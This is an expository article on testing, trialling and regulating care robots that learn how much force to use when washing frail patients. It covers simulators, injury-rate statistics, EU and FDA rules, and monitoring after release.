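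Some machines built for training doctors simulate pain when someone presses on them. *Palpation Alters Auditory Pain Expressions with Gender-Specific Variations in Robopatients* (Sirithunge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes one with a silicone abdomen, 20 cm square and 3 cm thick, that rests on four force sensors. When pressed, the machine plays a sound of pain and projects a matching expression onto an artificial face. A washing robot could practise on such a machine, and engineers could time how long the robot takes to ease off after a sound of pain.

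The machine's pain comes from a formula that its designers chose:

pain intensity = 5 × force in newtons

The scale runs from 0 to 100, so the pain score reaches its maximum at 20 N. In the pain-onset study, half of the healthy women felt no pain on the abdomen until about 25 N. A robot that learned to stay below 10 N on this machine would have learned only about the formula, not about abdomens. The sensors also measure only total downward force, so a flat hand and the corner of a tool produce the same groan when they press equally hard.

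Nadipineni, Sirithunge and colleagues (2025), in *Auditory—Tactile Congruence for Synthesis of Adaptive Pain Expressions in RoboPatients*, asked 20 healthy adults to judge whether the pain sounds they heard matched the force of their presses. Each adult pressed 384 times, enough to try every combination of four forces, four volumes, four pitches and six recordings, for a total of 7,680 presses. They agreed with the sounds more often at higher forces, and pitch mattered more than volume. Because the participants did the pressing and were not pressed themselves, their answers show how people expect pain to sound but not when it begins.

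The artificial face has a similar weakness when used to test a care robot. It shows pain with four movements that all belong to the PSPI pain score, so a detector based on that score would look for exactly the movements the designers built in. Testers could make the task more realistic by covering half the face, delaying the groan, or leaving out the reaction to every other painful press.

Healthy volunteers are the first people in the series whose reactions nobody has programmed. Researchers could use a probe to measure the force at which each volunteer starts to feel pain, withhold the result from the robot, and compare it with the robot's estimate. They could also give each volunteer a switch that the robot cannot read, to press at every uncomfortable touch. Comparing the presses with the robot's records would show how many uncomfortable touches it missed. The switch test works at forces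 that are uncomfortable but not yet painful.

The first patients should be people who can say what they feel. The robot would wash one part of the body under a low force limit set by a nurse, with a carer at the stop switch. Because patients get bruises even without the robot, the trial needs a comparison. Each patient could have two weeks of washing by the robot and two by carers, in random order, with a few days between them so that late bruises from the first period appear before the second begins. A nurse who does not know who did the washing would record new marks every day.

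Few of the robots described so far have come near this stage. PrioriTouch was tested in simulation and then with eight able-bodied volunteers, and AIREC has carried only a mannequin.

### How a robot can pass a test built on its own assumptions

Suppose a program assumes that people complain about half of all painful strokes, and its makers test it on simulated people who do exactly that. The test can reveal programming errors, but it cannot show whether real people complain that often, because the simulated people were programmed to.

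In an invented example, a robot starts at 5 N and adds 1 N after every 10 strokes without a complaint. All the simulated people feel pain above 10 N, so the painful strokes begin at 11 N. The result depends almost entirely on how often these people speak up:

| Painful strokes that lead to a complaint | Average number of painful strokes up to the first complaint | Chance of reaching 12 N without a complaint | Chance of reaching 15 N without a complaint |
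|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| One in five | 5 | 11% | 0.01% |
| One in twenty | 20 | 60% | 13% |
| None | – | 100% | 100% |

If makers tested their robot only on the first kind of person, they would think it almost perfect, but with a patient of the last kind it would keep adding force until it reached its maximum.

It helps if a different team writes the simulated people and keeps the settings secret until the learning program is finished. That team should contradict the program's assumptions in at least four ways:

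- The prior is wrong. Some people have a quarter of the pain threshold the program expects, and some bruise at a force that does not hurt them.
- Winces go missing. Some people never complain, others wince at cold water, and the robot's arm sometimes blocks its view of the face.
- Injuries appear late. A bruise shows after one to three days, and carers record only some of the bruises.
- Sensitivity changes suddenly. An infection halves someone's threshold overnight, or a painkiller hides the pain for six hours.

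These problems matter most in combination, since a patient with an infection may also be too tired to complain. Suppose a woman's threshold drops overnight from 16 N to 8 N while her robot is using 12 N. If she complains about one painful stroke in five, and the robot waits for three complaints before it lowers the force, she will receive an average of 15 painful strokes before the force is lowered.

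When a robot fails such a test, its makers learn of a fault they can repair. Passing is weaker evidence. A robot that hurts 2% of the simulated people may hurt a different share of real patients, because the testers invented the proportions of silent, fragile and feverish people.

### What should a trial report?

Developers should choose their measures before a trial begins, or they may be tempted to pick the flattering ones afterwards. An average comfort score is not enough. Five measures would give a much fuller picture:

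| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Force above the person's limit | How often, how far and for how long the load exceeded it, for each person separately |
| Worst-served person | The same figures for whoever had the worst result |
| Missed complaints | Share of uncomfortable touches that the robot did not register |
| Time to a usable limit | Washes and painful touches before the robot could do the task within the limit, and the number of people for whom it never could |
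| Task success | Share of washes that got the person clean, or held them securely, within their limit |

Results for the worst-served person need a separate line because averages can hide harm to one person. Suppose a robot washes 20 people with 200 strokes each. It stays within the limit for 19 of them, but with one woman it presses 5 N too hard on 80 strokes. Across all 4,000 strokes, 98% are within the limit and the average excess is only 0.1 N, even though the woman may be covered in bruises.

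A robot can also improve on one measure by getting worse on another, for instance by washing too lightly to clean the patient. Researchers know a real person's limit only as a range, so they should count any force above the lower end as too much.

### How many people must the robot wash without an injury?

Suppose eight volunteers try a robot and none of them suffers an injury. If the robot's true rate is p, meaning that it injures a share p of the people it washes, the chance that n people all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

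p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A robot that injured about 31% of the people it washed would still have a 1 in 20 chance of washing eight people without injuring any of them.

| People washed without an injury | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that the injury rate is below 0.1%, a trial needs about 3,000 independent cases without an injury. If one injury occurs, it needs about 4,700 cases, and if two occur, about 6,300. A robot with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still have only a 22% chance of washing 3,000 people without an injury.

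The calculation works only if the cases are independent, and repeated contacts with one person are not. Washing one woman 15 times, at 200 strokes a wash, could produce 3,000 harmless strokes, but they would be evidence only about her skin.

Counting whole washes leaves the same problem. Suppose one person in 20 has skin that the robot tears in one wash out of ten, and everybody else is safe. The average risk is 0.5% per wash, five times the target of 0.1%. If developers test the robot on ten people, with 300 washes each, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten has such skin and all 3,000 washes are harmless. If they test it on 3,000 people, with one wash each, they should expect about 15 skin tears.

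A common correction gives a rough idea of how much repeated washes are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of washes, m is the number per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). With 3,000 washes, 300 per person and an invented ρ of 0.05, the effective number of independent washes is about 188. Even if none of 188 independent washes caused an injury, that would not rule out an injury rate of 1.6%. People in the same care home also share a robot and its faults, so developers should test in several homes.

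Each group of patients needs its own calculation. If only 30 of the 3,000 people take blood thinners and none of them is injured, their injury rate could still be 9.5%.

Common injuries are easier to study than rare ones, but they require a comparison with ordinary care. In the earlier example, 6% of patients without the robot and 9% with it got a new bruise on one arm in any three days. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 1,200 people washed by the robot and another 1,200 washed by carers. The trial would need fewer people if each patient were washed by both.

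### Which rules apply in December 2026?

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. The closest standard for a robot that washes people is ISO 13482, which covers service robots and whose current edition dates from 2014. In June 2026, its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval. The draft sets safety requirements for physical contact between robots and people but does not cover medical applications.

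ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. The 2025 edition added requirements for robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Makers of care robots can learn from its methods, but its force limits, taken from ISO/TS 15066, are far too high for frail patients. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a planned standard for what industrial and service robots have in common, was still a working draft in April 2026.

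In the European Union, following a standard is voluntary. If a maker follows one that the EU has officially listed, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

#### The Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, will replace a directive from 2006. Under the new rules, the maker must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in a risk assessment. The maker must also prevent the machine and its operator, even while the machine is learning, from making any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation.

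A robot may adjust its force only if no adjustment could be hazardous, which is hard to ensure with frail patients. Suppose the maker sets a ceiling of 15 N, and a woman's arm bruises at 11 N. If the robot goes from 10 N to 12 N, it injures her while staying under the ceiling. The maker would have to choose a ceiling that is safe for the most fragile person the robot may wash, or require a nurse to set a lower one for each patient. If a nurse later raises that ceiling, that change must also be one that could not be hazardous.

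Several other requirements matter for care:

- A machine that changes its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- An emergency stop must not create new risks, and it may trigger protective movements. A lifting robot could lower the patient onto the bed instead of freezing with her in the air.
- A power cut must not cause a hazard either, so the robot cannot simply drop a leg it is holding.

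The regulation's section on ergonomics requires makers to minimise discomfort and stress for the "operator", meaning anyone who runs, adjusts, cleans or moves the machine. A patient who lies still while a robot washes her is probably only an "exposed person", whom the regulation protects against risks to health and safety. It may therefore give less weight to her discomfort than to the nurse's when there is no injury.

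Makers also have a reason to keep the learning program separate from the safety system. If a self-changing program performs a safety function, the regulation requires a stricter assessment before sale. A maker could avoid this by building in a fixed force limiter, calling that the safety function, and describing the learned limit below it as a comfort feature. That would be reasonable if the fixed limiter alone kept every patient safe. But if a patient bruises well below the fixed limit, only the learned limit protects her, so it should get the stricter assessment.

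The regulation exempts machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories. A trial lasting months in a care home would be hard to fit under that exemption.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on makers of "high-risk" AI, which can include AI that keeps a product safe. These duties would have applied directly to machinery, but the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

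Trade unionists object to the wait for the new requirements. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, with no record to show the driver why. Until the requirements apply, makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protection the law does not guarantee. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the requested standards had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

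The gap is only partial, because EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the general health and safety requirements for machines still apply in the meantime. From January 2027 these include a duty to record data about a self-changing machine's safety decisions and keep them for a year. The records are only for national authorities that ask for them, so this rule gives a family no right to see them to find out why a robot bruised their mother.

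The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" as a component that its maker intends to reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people. Features meant only for convenience or user assistance do not have a safety function. A learned force limit might still meet the definition even if its maker called it a convenience, because its failure could injure someone.

#### Rules for medical devices

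A robot that its maker sells for a medical purpose may be a medical device. Medical-device law then takes precedence over the Machinery Regulation for the risks it covers, because the European Union gives priority to the more specific law. Unlike machinery, medical devices remain directly subject to the AI Act, whose high-risk rules for such products start on 2 August 2028. According to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission can remove AI Act duties that medical-device law already covers equally well.

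American rules deal more directly with software that changes after approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) invites manufacturers of medical devices with AI to describe future changes in a plan. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan includes the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, but other changes may still need one.

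For a washing robot, the plan might allow the force limit on a patient's arm to vary between 2 and 8 N, rising by at most 1 N a week. It would include the tests with silent and fragile simulated patients and an account of what happens if the robot gets a limit wrong. Raising the top of the range to 15 N, or teaching the robot to lift legs, would probably need a new application.

### Should the robot stop learning after approval?

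A robot that has stopped learning is the easiest to approve. It could find the woman's limit during two supervised weeks and then keep it until a nurse changes it. Everyone would know which limit the robot uses, and the limit could not rise because she stayed silent during several washes. But her skin and health will change. If the robot sets the limit at 8 N in March and an infection lowers her threshold to 6 N in May, it will hurt her at every wash until somebody resets it.

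A robot that keeps learning can respond on the same day, but its force limit can also drift. Suppose it raises the limit by 0.5 N after each week without a complaint. If a patient never complains, the limit will rise from 8 N to 15 N in 14 weeks, although she has given the robot no evidence that 15 N is safe.

Letting the robot adjust its limits within a fixed outer limit avoids the worst problems of both unchangeable limits and unrestricted updates. For wiping, the robot could lower its force at any time, but a nurse would have to check the patient's skin and approve each increase, and the robot could never change the outer limit. Holding and lifting also need a minimum force to prevent falls.

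If a patient stays silent, the robot can increase its force to its upper limit, so developers should test that limit as if the robot would use it on everyone. If 8 N is too much for some of the intended patients, testing at an average of 4 N will not reveal the danger.

When the robot adjusts one patient's limit, it changes only a number in the program, so developers can test the program in advance with thousands of different histories of complaints and silence. When they retrain the program, for instance to recognise winces better, its behaviour may change for every patient, and the old tests no longer apply. For now, it is safest to freeze the program, let each patient's limit change within its bounds, and repeat the tests before releasing a new version.

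Similarly, the Machinery Regulation requires a maker to include foreseeable software updates and intended changes in behaviour in the original risk assessment. Anyone who later makes an unplanned change must carry out a new assessment if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new protective measures.

### Monitoring after release

Even a large trial can miss rare injuries. Suppose 500 robots each wash one patient a day, and a certain injury happens once in 10,000 washes. The robots would cause about 18 of these injuries a year. But in a trial where 3,000 people had one wash each, there would be only a 26% chance of even one occurring.

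To notice such injuries, the maker needs reports from all the care homes and an estimate of how many injuries to expect. If carers normally report five skin tears a month among these patients, 11 or more will occur by chance in only about 1.4% of months, so 11 reports would be a good reason to investigate. The method depends on steady reporting. If busy carers gradually stop filling in forms, the number of reports can stay flat while injuries rise.

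The robots' own records can give an earlier warning. The maker should check them for patients whose limit keeps rising or is at the ceiling, and for patients who have not complained for weeks. A nurse should then visit these patients and examine their skin.

The maker should first release a new software version to a few robots and keep the old version ready. A trial this small catches only serious faults. If 25 robots, each with its own patient, run the new version for a month without an injury, the share of patients it injures within a month could still be 11%. The maker should therefore compare injuries between versions for much longer, which requires recording the version each robot used for each wash.

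The Machinery Regulation requires makers to enable a log of safety-software versions that goes back five years, but only for the authorities. Care homes need these logs to find out what caused a bruise, so they should insist on access in their contracts. By August 2028, the requirements for AI in machinery must also reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans for the AI Act by 2 September 2027.

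Before release, the maker should decide which findings would make it lower the ceiling on every robot and who can give the order. For wiping, it can send out a lower ceiling the same day. For holding and lifting, suddenly lowering the ceiling could make the robots let patients fall, so the maker should tell care homes to stop using that function until someone has found the cause.
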